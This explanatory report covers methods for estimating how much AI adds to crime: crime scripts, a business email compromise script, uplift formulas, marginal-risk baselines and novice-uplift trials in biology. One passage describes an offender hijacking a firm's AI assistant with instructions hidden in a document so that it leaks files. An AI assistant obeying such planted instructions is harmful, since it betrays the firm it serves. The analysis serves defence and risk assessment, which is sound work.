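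Complex crimes consist of several smaller scripts joined together. Cornish's example, the theft and resale of cars under false identities, has at least five scenes: theft, concealment, disguise, marketing and disposal. If offenders have two ways of doing each, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible routes, though only a few will work well enough to become routine. Different people may perform different scenes, and prosecutors often charge the parts separately. The ten-network study found a very similar pattern in malware schemes almost thirty years later. A script can describe this division without putting the whole enterprise into one category.

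Cornish wanted analysts to build scripts from interviews with offenders about specific crimes, including failed and abandoned attempts, and to combine these accounts with police information and crime surveys. Online, researchers can sometimes watch a single step directly. Bernard-Jones and colleagues set up thirty Gmail accounts in English, Romanian and Greek, hid fake bank details in fifteen of them, leaked the passwords, and recorded what intruders did over fifteen days. Intruders were more likely to find the bank details in the Greek accounts than in the others, and spent longest there, although the researchers had expected Greek to be an obstacle. The researchers suggest that the intruders used online translation tools to search in Greek.

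The experiment was small, and the researchers could not see what the intruders typed into the search box. Still, it shows why an analyst needs a script before assessing what AI contributes. Translation software may already have removed the language barrier to searching a stolen mailbox by 2017. A chatbot that translates Greek would then add little at that step, but it might add a lot when the thief has to write to a Greek victim and sound like a colleague.

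Researchers have since written scripts for many crimes with an online element. Lusthaus's examples include the trade in pharmaceuticals, forged identity documents, and card fraud and phone scams in Vietnam. Ife and colleagues describe a romance scam in four steps. The fraudster sets up a fake account on a dating service, finds a suitable victim, spends time winning their trust, and asks for money. A chatbot that can keep up thousands of conversations changes the third step far more than the other three.

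The purpose of a script is to find intervention points, the steps at which someone could stop or hinder the offence. Cornish matched known prevention measures to particular scenes, and noted that some criminal offences, such as conspiracy and going equipped to steal, also apply to the early scenes. Cornish and Clarke (2003) later listed 25 prevention techniques, which Ife and colleagues group by whether they increase the effort a crime takes, raise its risks, reduce its rewards, reduce provocations or remove excuses. Ife and colleagues also warn that offenders may respond by changing their methods or moving elsewhere, which takes almost no effort online.

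### Kill chains and catalogues of techniques

Computer security specialists developed their own step-by-step models. In the best known early one, the Cyber Kill Chain, the defence company Lockheed Martin divides an attack on a computer system into seven steps, beginning with reconnaissance. Ife and colleagues regard it as a crime script that defenders already use for intrusions. It works less well for crimes that involve little or no intrusion, because its steps include installing malicious software on the victim's system, which a fraudster who only writes a persuasive email does not do.

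ATT&CK, which the American non-profit MITRE maintains, is a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers have used. Cisco Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, compared the two models with crime scripts in August 2026. It considers the kill chain too rigid for many attacks. MITRE's Attack Flow is more flexible because it lets analysts link techniques from the catalogue into diagrams with branches and loops, but the diagrams can daunt people without technical training. A crime script describes the attack in everyday language, so the people who approve payments can read it and point out where it differs from what happens in their office.

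Another advantage of scripts for sorting AI threats is that they can include ordinary criminal work. The money mules in the ten networks belong in a script as much as the programmers do. A technical model is still better for the technical steps, where an analyst needs to know exactly which technique an AI model can perform. An analyst can write a script for the whole offence and use ATT&CK to fill in one or two of its steps.

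### A script for business email compromise

In business email compromise, an offender poses as someone trusted, often a senior manager, and asks a person who handles an organisation's money to make a payment. *How a 'Quick Favor' Email Can Redirect a Client's Refund* (Carr, 2026) puts reported losses for 2025 at about $3 billion. The invented fraudster who sends fake supplier emails to small firms commits a closely related crime.

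Cisco Talos published a seven-step script for the version in which the message appears to come from a superior. In steps 1 to 4, the offender does the research needed to identify a target, decide whom to impersonate and settle on a pretext. The offender tailors the message to the organisation in step 5 and delivers it in step 6. In step 7, the victim either recognises the fraud or pays. If the victim pays, the offender quickly launders the money before anyone discovers the deception.

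An analyst can mark each step as unchanged if the offender does it much as before, faster or cheaper if AI saves time or money, and newly possible if the offender could not have done it without AI. Like practical dependence, the last mark may apply to some offenders and not others. The marks below are based on Cisco Talos's account of the steps AI can help with.

| Step | What happens | What AI changes | Mark |
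|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | The offender researches the target, the person to impersonate and the pretext | AI can automate the research | Cheaper (all four) |
| 5 | The offender tailors the message | AI can write credible requests that suit the organisation | Cheaper for a skilled writer, newly possible for someone who cannot write convincingly in the victim's language |
| 6 | The offender delivers the message | Little, as email could already reach large numbers of people | Unchanged |
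| 7 | The victim decides whether to pay | The decision is the same, though the message may be more convincing | Unchanged |
| Afterwards | The offender moves the money | Little, as the offender still needs accounts to receive it | Unchanged |

No step in the table needs AI in principle, so the fraud as a whole is AI-amplified. The marks also show that AI contributes to the research and the writing. A bank looking for stolen money passing through its accounts faces much the same problem as before, though perhaps on a larger scale.

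How much AI matters to an offence depends on how difficult or expensive each step used to be for the offender, and whether that step was limiting the offence. The number of steps AI helps with, here five out of seven, is a poor measure because it depends on how the analyst divides the offence. If Cisco Talos had treated the research as one step, AI would help with two steps out of four for the same fraud. Other analysts divide fraud differently, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses six stages when it tests what AI models add.

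When an offender hijacks a firm's AI assistant with instructions hidden in a document, the assistant has to follow those instructions, a step that even the most skilled offender could not have carried out before AI. Getting the document to the firm and selling the stolen files resemble steps in older kinds of theft. An offence depends on AI only if every workable way to commit it includes a step that needs AI, which is true of hijacking the assistant but not of stealing files in general.

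### Why small organisations become worth attacking

Business email compromise used to be mainly a problem for larger organisations, because researching a target took so much time that only a large payment made it worthwhile. Cisco Talos argues that automated research lets offenders switch from a few valuable targets to many less valuable ones.

Cheaper labour makes poorer victims worth targeting, as it does in romance scams, but here the cost of moving the money also matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that researching and writing to each target costs an offender £100 in labour and that one target in 50 pays. Each success then costs £5,000. If moving each payment through a mule's account costs another £150, whatever its size, requests below £5,150 aren't worth making. If AI cuts the cost per target to £2, each success costs £100, and the smallest worthwhile payment falls to £250. A volunteer-run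 club that could never have lost £5,150 in one transfer might easily lose £250.

In this example, the cost of moving the money has risen from about 3 per cent of the smallest worthwhile payment to 60 per cent. AI has not changed that step, but the step matters much more than it did because it is now the main factor in which victims are worth targeting. If mules became harder to find, the victims who pay least would be the first to become unprofitable again. Labelling the whole offence "amplified" would not show that this step had become more important.

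The evidence for the shift to smaller victims is weaker than the argument for it. In April 2026 Cisco Talos described an attempted fraud against a small community association. The treasurer received an email, apparently from the chair, asking for a bank transfer. It used the right names and a believable sum, but the reason was vague and the tone seemed slightly wrong, so the treasurer phoned the chair, who knew nothing about it. Cisco Talos infers from the size of the target that AI has changed the economics of the fraud, but presents no direct evidence that the offender used AI. A patient fraudster could have written the same messages without it in an afternoon.

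Figures from security companies are mixed. Fortra reports that the average amount requested in wire transfer attacks was $51,453 in August 2026, up 17 per cent from July. If offenders were turning to small victims on a large scale, one might expect the average to fall. But one month's change proves little, and a company that sells security to businesses may see few of the emails sent to sports clubs and parish charities.

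A campaign that Microsoft found in early August fits neither the old pattern nor the one that Cisco Talos describes. *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* (Smalley, 2026) describes more than a million emails that impersonated senior executives and told accounts departments to pay nearly $50,000. Microsoft's researchers saw signs of AI assistance, and they attribute offenders' growing ability to tailor messages to AI. If they are right, easier tailoring may not push offenders towards small sums, and some may instead ask a very large number of firms for a large sum. An analyst advising a charity should worry about small requests and one advising a manufacturer about large ones, but both can use the same seven steps.

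### How scripts can mislead

Analysts write scripts from the cases they know about, which are a poor sample because they leave out successful offenders who were never caught. Some steps of a crime are also better documented than others. Cornish noticed that police knew more about how car thieves disguised vehicles than about how they chose and took them, because the disguise mattered for detection. Lusthaus finds a similar imbalance in malware schemes, where researchers know more about the mule groups than about the people who write the software or infect the machines. When an analyst marks a poorly documented step as "unchanged", the reason may only be that nobody has looked for a change.

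Some scripts are not based on cases. Cisco Talos introduces its seven steps as a script that "we can imagine" for the attack. This can help explain the fraud to a treasurer, but it is not evidence that offenders work that way. The script also covers only one version of the fraud. In August 2026 gift cards accounted for 47.4 per cent of the attacks that Fortra recorded, and wire transfers for 16.2 per cent. However, most of the losses that Carr reports for 2025 moved by wire transfer. A script for the most common attack will therefore differ from one for the most expensive, especially in the steps after payment.

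SC Media's *How attackers engineer BECs against specific organizations* draws on nearly 800,000 attacks to argue that there is no "single playbook" for this fraud. Offenders adjust their tactics to the organisation's size, structure and the way authority works in it. The commentary comes from a company with a commercial interest in the data it describes, but the conclusion is consistent with Cornish's warning against generalising too early. An analyst covering both a payroll office and a volunteer treasurer should write a separate track for each.

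Scripts also suggest a fixed order, but offenders do not always follow one. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guidance for police analysts, describes a script as a set of standard actions "performed in a particular order", as in a play. Cornish had said that offenders skip scenes, repeat them, run them side by side or change plan when something goes wrong. They have to, because they work among people who would stop them if they could. The attempt on the community association did not run straight from step 1 to step 7 either. The treasurer replied to the first email to ask for the recipient's details, and the fraudster wrote back promptly, so the offence went from the victim back to the writing and delivery of a message. These loops matter when AI is involved, because a chatbot can write a suitable reply at any hour, and a script that runs in one direction has no place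 to record that.

Ekblom and Gill (2015) argue in *Rewriting the Script* that the theory Cornish took from cognitive science was rather unclear, and too narrow for the research that now relies on it. A script can mean the knowledge in an offender's head or an analyst's description of what happened. For an experienced car thief, the two may be nearly the same. They differ when an offender asks a chatbot what to do next at every stage, because the offence then follows a script that the offender never learned. Cornish assumed that offenders need both knowledge and practice, so an interviewer could learn the procedure from them. An offender who relied on a chatbot might reveal very little in an interview, and the chat records would be a better source.

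The most serious problem with marking each step as unchanged, easier or newly possible is that it assumes the old steps still exist, when AI can change which steps there are. Much of the work in organised cybercrime consists of finding people with the right skills and checking that they can be trusted. The leader of CarderPlanet, an online forum for card fraudsters that opened in 2001, argued that no one could do everything and that offenders had to work with others. Lusthaus lists coders, translators, forgers and people who talk to banks among the roles in malware schemes. An offender who can get some of that work from an AI system may stop recruiting for it. The recruitment step then disappears, along with the risk that a recruit will cheat the offender or talk to the police. A table of the old steps would show several of them becoming easier, but not that one person had replaced a group.

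New steps can appear in the same way. In Cornish's example from the 1980s, some people who had learned to use the telephone system secretly and for free moved on to breaking into computers over the same lines. Going through the steps of telephone fraud and asking how each might change could not have revealed computer hacking. Something similar may be happening with email. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports research showing that AI email assistants can speed up business email compromise. A script built from cases that predate these assistants would have no scene for them.

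One precaution is to write a second script that starts from the offender's goal rather than from known cases. The analyst first asks what must be true for the money to reach the offender, then who or what could make it true. In business email compromise, someone with authority to pay must believe the request, the payment must go through, and an account must be ready to receive it. Research, writing and delivery are ways of meeting the first condition, and AI may provide others. If the second script reaches the goal without a step the first treats as essential, the analyst should ask what that step was for and not assume that a safeguard there will still stop anyone.

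## Calculating what AI adds to a threat

Marking a step as cheaper or newly possible records where AI helps an offender. A bank or a police force also needs to know how much extra harm follows. To work that out, analysts estimate the harm with and without AI and compare the two. Murray and colleagues build each estimate from four quantities:

expected yearly harm = offenders × attempts per offender × chance of success × damage per success

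"Expected" means the average over many possible years, so a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million counts as an expected loss of $10,000. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula but combines offenders and attempts into one factor, the number of attacks. The amount AI adds is the total with AI minus the total without it.

The analyst works out the chance of success from the crime script. If the offence needs every step, the analyst multiplies together the chances of completing each one, counting only the attempts that reached it. Suppose, in an invented supplier fraud, that half the emails get past the filters, 5 per cent of the clerks who read one believe it, and 80 per cent of the payments reach the offender before anyone stops them. The chance of success is 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.02, or 2 per cent.

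AI could help most at the steps that fail most often. The fraud succeeds 2 per cent of the time. That would rise to 2.5 per cent if no bank ever stopped a payment, and to 40 per cent if every clerk believed the message.

The calculation changes when an offender has more than one route. An attacker might have a 10 per cent chance of getting into a network by phishing and a 20 per cent chance of getting in through a software flaw. If the two are independent and the attacker tries both, both fail 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 per cent of the time, so the attacker gets in 28 per cent of the time.

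Murray and colleagues describe three kinds of uplift, each of which changes part of the formula. Volume uplift is the number of attempts with AI divided by the number without it. Efficacy uplift is the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it. Target uplift is access to more valuable or better defended victims, and they give no simple equation for it. It should raise the damage per success, but it may also lower the chance of success, since richer victims can afford better defences.

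### Two invented threats with the same total

| Invented threat | Offenders | Attempts each per year | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud without AI | 100 | 50 | 0.02 | $10,000 | $1 million |
| Fraud with AI | 100 | 250 | 0.03 | $6,000 | $4.5 million |
| Rare severe attack without AI | 20 | 1 | 0.0001 | $500 million | $1 million |
| Rare severe attack with AI | 20 | 1 | 0.00045 | $500 million | $4.5 million |

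In both cases AI adds $3.5 million a year, but in different ways. The fraudsters send five times as many emails, and a larger share of the emails fool clerks, so the number of successful frauds rises from 100 a year to 750. The average loss falls because some of the new victims have less to lose. Volume uplift is 5, efficacy uplift is 1.5 and damage per success falls to 0.6 of what it was, so total losses are 5 × 1.5 × 0.6 = 4.5 times as high.

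The severe attack needs three steps, with chances of success of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.1. AI raises the chance for the hardest step from 0.01 to 0.045 and changes nothing else. Volume uplift is therefore 1 (no change), and efficacy uplift is 4.5.

The share of the fraud's extra $3.5 million due to each cause depends on the order of the calculation. Raising the number of attempts adds $4 million if the analyst does this first, but $6 million if the analyst has already raised the success rate. Murray and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the logarithms of the ratios, which can be added in any order. By their method, the rise in attempts makes up 64 per cent of all the movement in the fraud, the better success rate 16 per cent, and the fall in damage, which works in the opposite direction, 20 per cent. In the severe attack, the chance of success accounts for all of the movement.

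The two threats would also look very different in police records. A police force would notice 650 extra frauds within a year. The severe attack would succeed about once in 500 years without AI and once in 111 years with it. AI would raise the chance of at least one success in a decade from 2 per cent to about 9 per cent, so a decade without a success is by far the most likely result either way. Evidence about the severe attack therefore has to come from other sources, such as experiments on its hardest step. The threats would also need different safeguards, since a limit on bulk messages would do a lot to prevent the fraud and almost nothing to prevent the attack.

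An average also doesn't show how bad the worst year could be. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm will exceed some amount, and that experts find rare, extreme losses hard to estimate. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit in London, reports a survey in which experts estimated both kinds of figure for AI-enabled worms, malicious programs that spread by themselves. If the capability became widely available, their median estimate of yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The median probability of at least one worm attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled. The sample was small and the evidence fragmentary, so the direction of these answers is more informative than their size.

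### A baseline of zero

Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 offenders each try ten times a year to hijack AI assistants like the firm's in the earlier example, which obeys instructions hidden in a document. If 5 per cent of attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $20,000, the expected harm is $300,000 a year. Without AI there would be no assistants to hijack, so the baseline is zero, as it is for any harm that depends on AI. Dividing by zero is undefined, so the analyst cannot calculate how many times worse AI makes the harm and can report only the absolute amount.

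A baseline of zero depends on how the analyst describes the harm. If the analyst describes it as the theft of company files, the baseline is above zero, because some of the same thieves would have bribed an employee instead. If those thefts would have cost $100,000 a year, AI adds $200,000 and the ratio is 3.

The baseline may also be zero for one group of offenders but not for everyone. Murray and colleagues mention unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant, which they assume does not happen now. The baseline number of such offenders is therefore zero, but a skilled state team might still manage the attack without AI. The harm is practically dependent on AI for the unskilled hackers, but an analyst can call it AI-dependent only if the baseline is zero for every possible offender.

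Analysts can also easily mistake a lack of recorded cases for a baseline of zero. The hypothetical severe attack would probably not appear in a century of police files, yet its baseline is $1 million a year. Entering zero because nobody has seen the attack would misclassify an AI-amplified crime as an AI-dependent harm.

The estimate is harder when the baseline is truly zero, because the analyst has no past figure to scale up and must choose the number of offenders and attempts from scratch. Murray and colleagues consider this a different modelling problem from estimating a change in an existing attack. They treat entirely new kinds of attack as a separate case that their method can't handle.

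Even where a ratio exists, it can mislead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. An AI system that makes a tiny threat ten times larger may add less harm than one that increases ordinary fraud by 10 per cent.

### The smallest theft worth attempting

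The formula takes the number of attempts as given, but offenders choose that number, and for theft the choice depends partly on cost. On average, an attempt is profitable if the amount stolen in a success is larger than the cost per attempt divided by the chance of success. If each attempt costs $200 and 2 per cent succeed, a successful theft must bring in at least $10,000 ($200 ÷ 0.02) to cover the cost. If AI cuts the cost to $2, that minimum falls to $100. The example of the volunteer-run club used the same calculation, with the cost of moving the money added.

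Cutting the cost of an attempt can lower this limit further than raising its success rate can. If AI left the cost at $200 but raised the success rate from 2 to 3 per cent, the limit would fall only to about $6,700. Even if every attempt succeeded, the limit would still be $200.

Some AI companies have defined dangerous capabilities in terms of cost or time. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), the company Magic set its threshold at a tenfold fall in the cost of attacks, and OpenAI proposed a more than twofold saving of time on key tasks in an early framework. At a 2 per cent success rate, Magic's threshold would lower the limit from $10,000 to $1,000. This threshold is clear and fairly easy to test, but it doesn't measure harm. To estimate harm, an analyst must also know how many people could lose between $1,000 and $10,000 and how well their banks protect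 them.

Cost therefore affects several terms of the formula at once. When small thefts become profitable, existing offenders make more attempts, new offenders join and the average loss falls. In a discussion beneath *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a plain-language account of the method Murray and colleagues used, a critic argued that the number of attacks might rise sharply once an attack became very profitable, and that defenders losing a lot of money would respond. The critic thought that asking experts directly about total damage might work better than multiplying many small estimates. The team replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that breaking a model into parts shows where the risk comes from. But it agreed that its models are static and treat the factors as independent.

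The critic has a good point about the total, and the team has one about the parts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop of 22 experts, also finds that modellers usually assume quantities are independent and can rarely justify it. Correcting the assumption takes a lot of work, since a model with five quantities has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten has 45. For a simple fraud, an easier fix is to work out the smallest worthwhile theft first and then choose the number of attempts to match.

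### Nine models of cyberattacks

The most detailed public use of the formula is the work of Murray and colleagues, published in December 2025 and led by SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. They chose nine scenarios, each with its own type of offender, target and method:

- phishing by amateurs
- data theft with bought passwords
- the theft and sale of login details
- denial of service attacks
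- ransomware against small firms
- ransomware against large firms
- sabotage of small infrastructure sites
- sabotage of large infrastructure sites
- espionage by the most capable states

Most of the baseline figures came from the previous two or three years, before offenders used AI widely. The baseline assumes that any AI offenders had, such as a chatbot, was too weak to solve even the easiest test task in the study. Good data were scarce because attackers don't publish their failures and victims often keep quiet.

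The team then had to link what an AI system can do in a test to what an offender could do with it. They used two sets of hacking tests, Cybench (40 competition-style puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software vulnerabilities). They asked experts, in effect, how likely a given offender would be to complete a given step with help from an AI system that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty.

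Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached agreed to take part. For every quantity, each gave a best guess, a highest and a lowest plausible value, and a level of confidence. The experts then discussed their disagreements in an online workshop and gave a second round of estimates. Each expert made 50 estimates per round, covering ten quantities at five levels of AI ability. This took so much time that they covered only ransomware against small firms.

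For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, answer as five simulated experts with different backgrounds. A human specialist checked the answers for implausible values. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from the estimated ranges and multiplied them, producing a range of possible totals for each scenario.

With the best AI systems of autumn 2025, the estimated harm rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and rose most for phishing by amateurs. It fell for ransomware against large firms and for state espionage. The simulated experts wrote that AI tools might mislead skilled teams or get in their way. Murray and colleagues also attribute the decreases to the simulated experts giving narrower and more even ranges than the baseline, which lowers the average when the baseline includes a few very large values. The two decreases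 are therefore weak evidence that AI hinders these offenders.

Across the nine models, the number of offenders, the chance of success and the damage each mattered in some scenarios but not in others. The number of attempts per offender was never the largest cause of change. The models showed no clear target uplift in ransomware, where the number of offenders attacking small firms rose but the number attacking large ones hardly did. For infrastructure, the number of offenders attacking large sites grew relative to the number attacking small ones.

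The reliability of these results depends mostly on the simulated experts, which the team could compare with human experts only for ransomware against small firms. In that scenario, the simulated estimates of probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average. The simulated estimates of quantities, such as the number of offenders, were up to 70 per cent lower, and the increase in total harm calculated from the human estimates could be more than ten times as large. If the other eight scenarios have the same bias, their totals are too low. The human experts also made mistakes, and one apparently ignored the baseline they were supposed to build on and gave a figure three times lower.

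Murray and colleagues warn against basing decisions on the exact numbers and recommend using them only to compare risks and see which way they move. Two further assumptions support that advice. The models assume that offenders can use the AI system as if it had no safeguards and that defenders do not improve. They therefore overstate the harm if safeguards work or if defenders use AI well.

The AI in the study is also out of date. The best system at the time solved 55 per cent of Cybench. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues put the top score at about 93 per cent and excluded the test as too easy. The SaferAI team had estimated considerably more harm from a system that could solve every task in both Cybench and BountyBench. Offenders may now have AI much closer to that level, although BountyBench was still far from solved.

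Anterola and colleagues applied the formula to cybercrime as a whole, starting from an estimated $500 billion in yearly damage without AI (plausible range $100 billion to $1 trillion). They estimated that a publicly available model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview of April 2026 would add $67.9 billion a year, about 73 per cent of it from low-skilled crime such as phishing and business email compromise. These figures are illustrative. The researchers chose the values for each type of attack to add up to $500 billion, so the large share of low-skilled crime is an assumption.

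They also left out defenders' use of AI, which they believe is most advanced against these crimes. If defenders stopped half of the added low-skilled crime, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. That would still be a large increase, but it means $67.9 billion is better read as an upper limit under the chosen assumptions than as a forecast.

### Marginal risk, step by step

Uplift measures what an offender gains from using AI. Marginal risk is the risk that an AI system adds beyond existing technology, after accounting for existing defences. If a chatbot doubles the number of scam emails but filters catch every extra one, the uplift in volume is a factor of 2 and the marginal risk is zero.

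Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a method for judging marginal risk. They were interested in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, so that users can run and alter the model themselves. The developer can't monitor how people use such a model or take it back. The method has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who the offenders are, what resources they have and how they would carry out the misuse. This is the threat model.
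2. Establish the existing risk without open-weight models, which supplies the baseline.
3. List the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. A model that repeats what is on Wikipedia adds little, and a filter may catch an AI-written email as easily as a human one. Fabricated images of child abuse, on the other hand, may overwhelm the police.
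5. Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk, including with AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues tried the method on two kinds of misuse and reached opposite conclusions. They judged the marginal risk low for finding flaws in software. Attackers already had good automatic tools for this, and defenders could use the same tools to find and fix the flaws first. The researchers knew of no case in which a malicious user had successfully automated this work with an open-weight model.

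The researchers reached a different conclusion about fabricated sexual images, for which they judged the marginal risk considerable. Photo editing already posed some risk, but users could adapt an open-weight image model to depict a particular person, and once someone shared the adapted version, people without any skill could use it. The models ran on ordinary laptops and phones, and users could easily bypass their built-in safeguards. Such images had already harmed real people. The researchers thought it more feasible to act against the adapted models and the distribution of images than to try to recall the general models.

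The judgement about software flaws dates from February 2024. Anterola and colleagues cite a system of AI agents that had found 203 confirmed, previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software by 2026. This does not settle the marginal risk, since defenders can use such systems too, but an analyst would now have to redo the analysis from the second step.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They concluded that those studies could not show on their own that open-weight models had increased the risk, though not that the studies were wrong. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) observes that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools.

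The method's creators acknowledge that it covers only known kinds of misuse. They also acknowledge that it can't show whether a model should be released, because it doesn't weigh the benefits against the risk.

### When the baseline moves

Marginal risk depends on the baseline, and each new AI system can become part of the baseline for the next. Suppose that the invented fraud causes $1 million of harm a year, and that a company accepts any new model that raises the harm by no more than 20 per cent over the previous model. If eight models in a row each raise it by exactly 20 per cent, all eight pass, and the yearly harm reaches $4.3 million. That is 330 per cent more than before the first model. The permitted increase also grows, from $200,000 for the first model to about $717,000 for the eighth.

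*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes the choice of baseline behind this example. A pre-AI baseline is the world without modern AI, for instance with the technology of 2023, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper notes that developers have been inconsistent about which they use, and that with a post-AI baseline every model may look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

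Some companies have gone further and compared their risks with those of competitors. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a GovAI policy brief, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all referred to this comparison in their safety policies, explicitly or by implication. The policies of Anthropic and OpenAI at the time allowed each company to relax its safeguards if a competitor had released an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. OpenAI added conditions, including that its safeguards would remain stronger than the competitor's.

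One reasonable argument for such a rule is that if offenders can already get the same help elsewhere, strict safeguards on one more model may be burdensome and prevent little harm. Williams and colleagues accept that marginal risk is generally sensible and easier to measure than total risk. But they point out that the argument about competitors holds for misuse only if offenders know about the other model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both together. They doubt that all three conditions are met. For example, a fraudster might use a famous chatbot because they have never heard of the more dangerous one.

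A company would also need to know how capable its competitor's model is and how well that model is safeguarded, but companies struggle to measure either even for their own models. If the company misjudges either, relaxing its own safeguards may raise the total risk. Even if every company judged its competitors perfectly, the rule would let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone.

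*Marginal Risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the marginal-risk argument by imagining two careless virus laboratories, each with a 1 per cent chance every month of causing a pandemic. Finding out about the other laboratory does not make either one's behaviour acceptable. The comparison works well for accidents, because each laboratory adds nearly a full percentage point to the total monthly risk, so its marginal risk is not small. It is weaker for misuse, where an offender with one adequate chatbot may gain very little from a second. An analyst therefore has to ask whether a new system adds to the chance of harm or only replaces one source of help with another.

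A fixed baseline prevents the gradual slide. OpenAI's 2025 framework, which Anterola and colleagues quote, used one for biological and chemical threats, comparing the help a model gives novices with the help they could get from tools available in 2021. But a fixed baseline can also make a new model seem responsible for harm that older models already make possible, such as emails the lone fraudster could already write with a free chatbot.

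An analyst can report both the increase over existing tools and the increase over a fixed baseline year, with a date for each. The first is more useful for deciding whether to release a particular model, provided the conditions about switching hold. The second is more useful for tracking the total increase, which someone outside any single company has to do, because each company mainly sees what its own models add.

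Jackson and colleagues expect reliable data on attacks without AI to grow scarce as AI becomes a routine, hard-to-see part of criminal work, which would make the fixed baseline harder to measure. Researchers may then be able to estimate uplift only by recruiting people and comparing what they can do with and without AI.

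## Choosing an uplift evaluation that fits the threat

Experiments that compare people with and without AI are slow and expensive, and each one answers a narrow question. An analyst can use the marks in a crime script to choose that question. If a step is newly possible for an offender, the analyst needs to test whether similar people complete it with AI and fail without it. If AI only makes a step faster or cheaper, nearly everyone would complete it either way, so counting completions would show almost no difference, even if AI had cut the work from a day to a minute. The analyst then has to measure cost, speed, the number of victims reached and the success rate per attempt.

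A single step may need both kinds of test, as writing the message does in business email compromise. For a fluent writer, timing the task is enough. For an offender who doesn't know the victim's language, the analyst could ask people who don't know it either to write a routine business email, half of them with a chatbot and half with ordinary translation software. Native speakers could then judge which emails a colleague might have written.

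### Trials for a step that used to stop people

In a controlled trial, researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without AI and give both groups the same task. Because assignment is random, a difference in results too large to be chance is probably due to the AI. The group without AI is the baseline, so its members should have whatever an offender without AI would use, which nearly always includes the internet.

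Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 people had only the internet. The models ran without the filters that companies use to block dangerous requests, so the trial measured what the models could contribute without those safeguards. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

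The main outcome, which the researchers chose in advance, was the share of people who completed three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) did so, and the difference was not significant.

That result is easy to overread because so few people in either group succeeded. The team had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial was too small to detect a moderate effect. The team calculated that it had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to roughly 12 per cent.

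The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that the success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Together, the two results make a very large uplift from the models of mid-2025 unlikely but leave a modest one quite possible.

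People with AI also got further even when they didn't finish, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. An offender with more than eight weeks might turn that progress into success. The volunteers were also poor judges of how much AI helped. Over the trial, people with AI grew less convinced that it helped, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Surveying people about uplift without measuring it could therefore give misleading results.

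### Tests on a screen

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices with models of much the same generation and found a far larger effect. All the tasks were done on a computer, and some took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Experts using the internet were also scored on four of the eight sets of tasks, and novices with AI outscored these experts on three of the four.

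The study had only 57 participants, and ten of them did all the written and multiple-choice work. Some had experience of evaluating language models, which a typical novice lacks. But the gap between 4.16 and 1.4 is too wide for these weaknesses alone to explain. The models don't explain it either, since both studies used models from the middle of 2025. The most likely reason is the type of task. A chatbot can supply the answer to a written question, but in a laboratory the user still has to do the physical work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, similarly concludes from the two studies that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

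An analyst therefore has to test the step that limits the offence. In the hypothetical severe attack, AI raised the chance of success only at the hardest of three steps. An on-screen test suits that step if it is planning, but will exaggerate the uplift, perhaps severalfold, if it is manual work.

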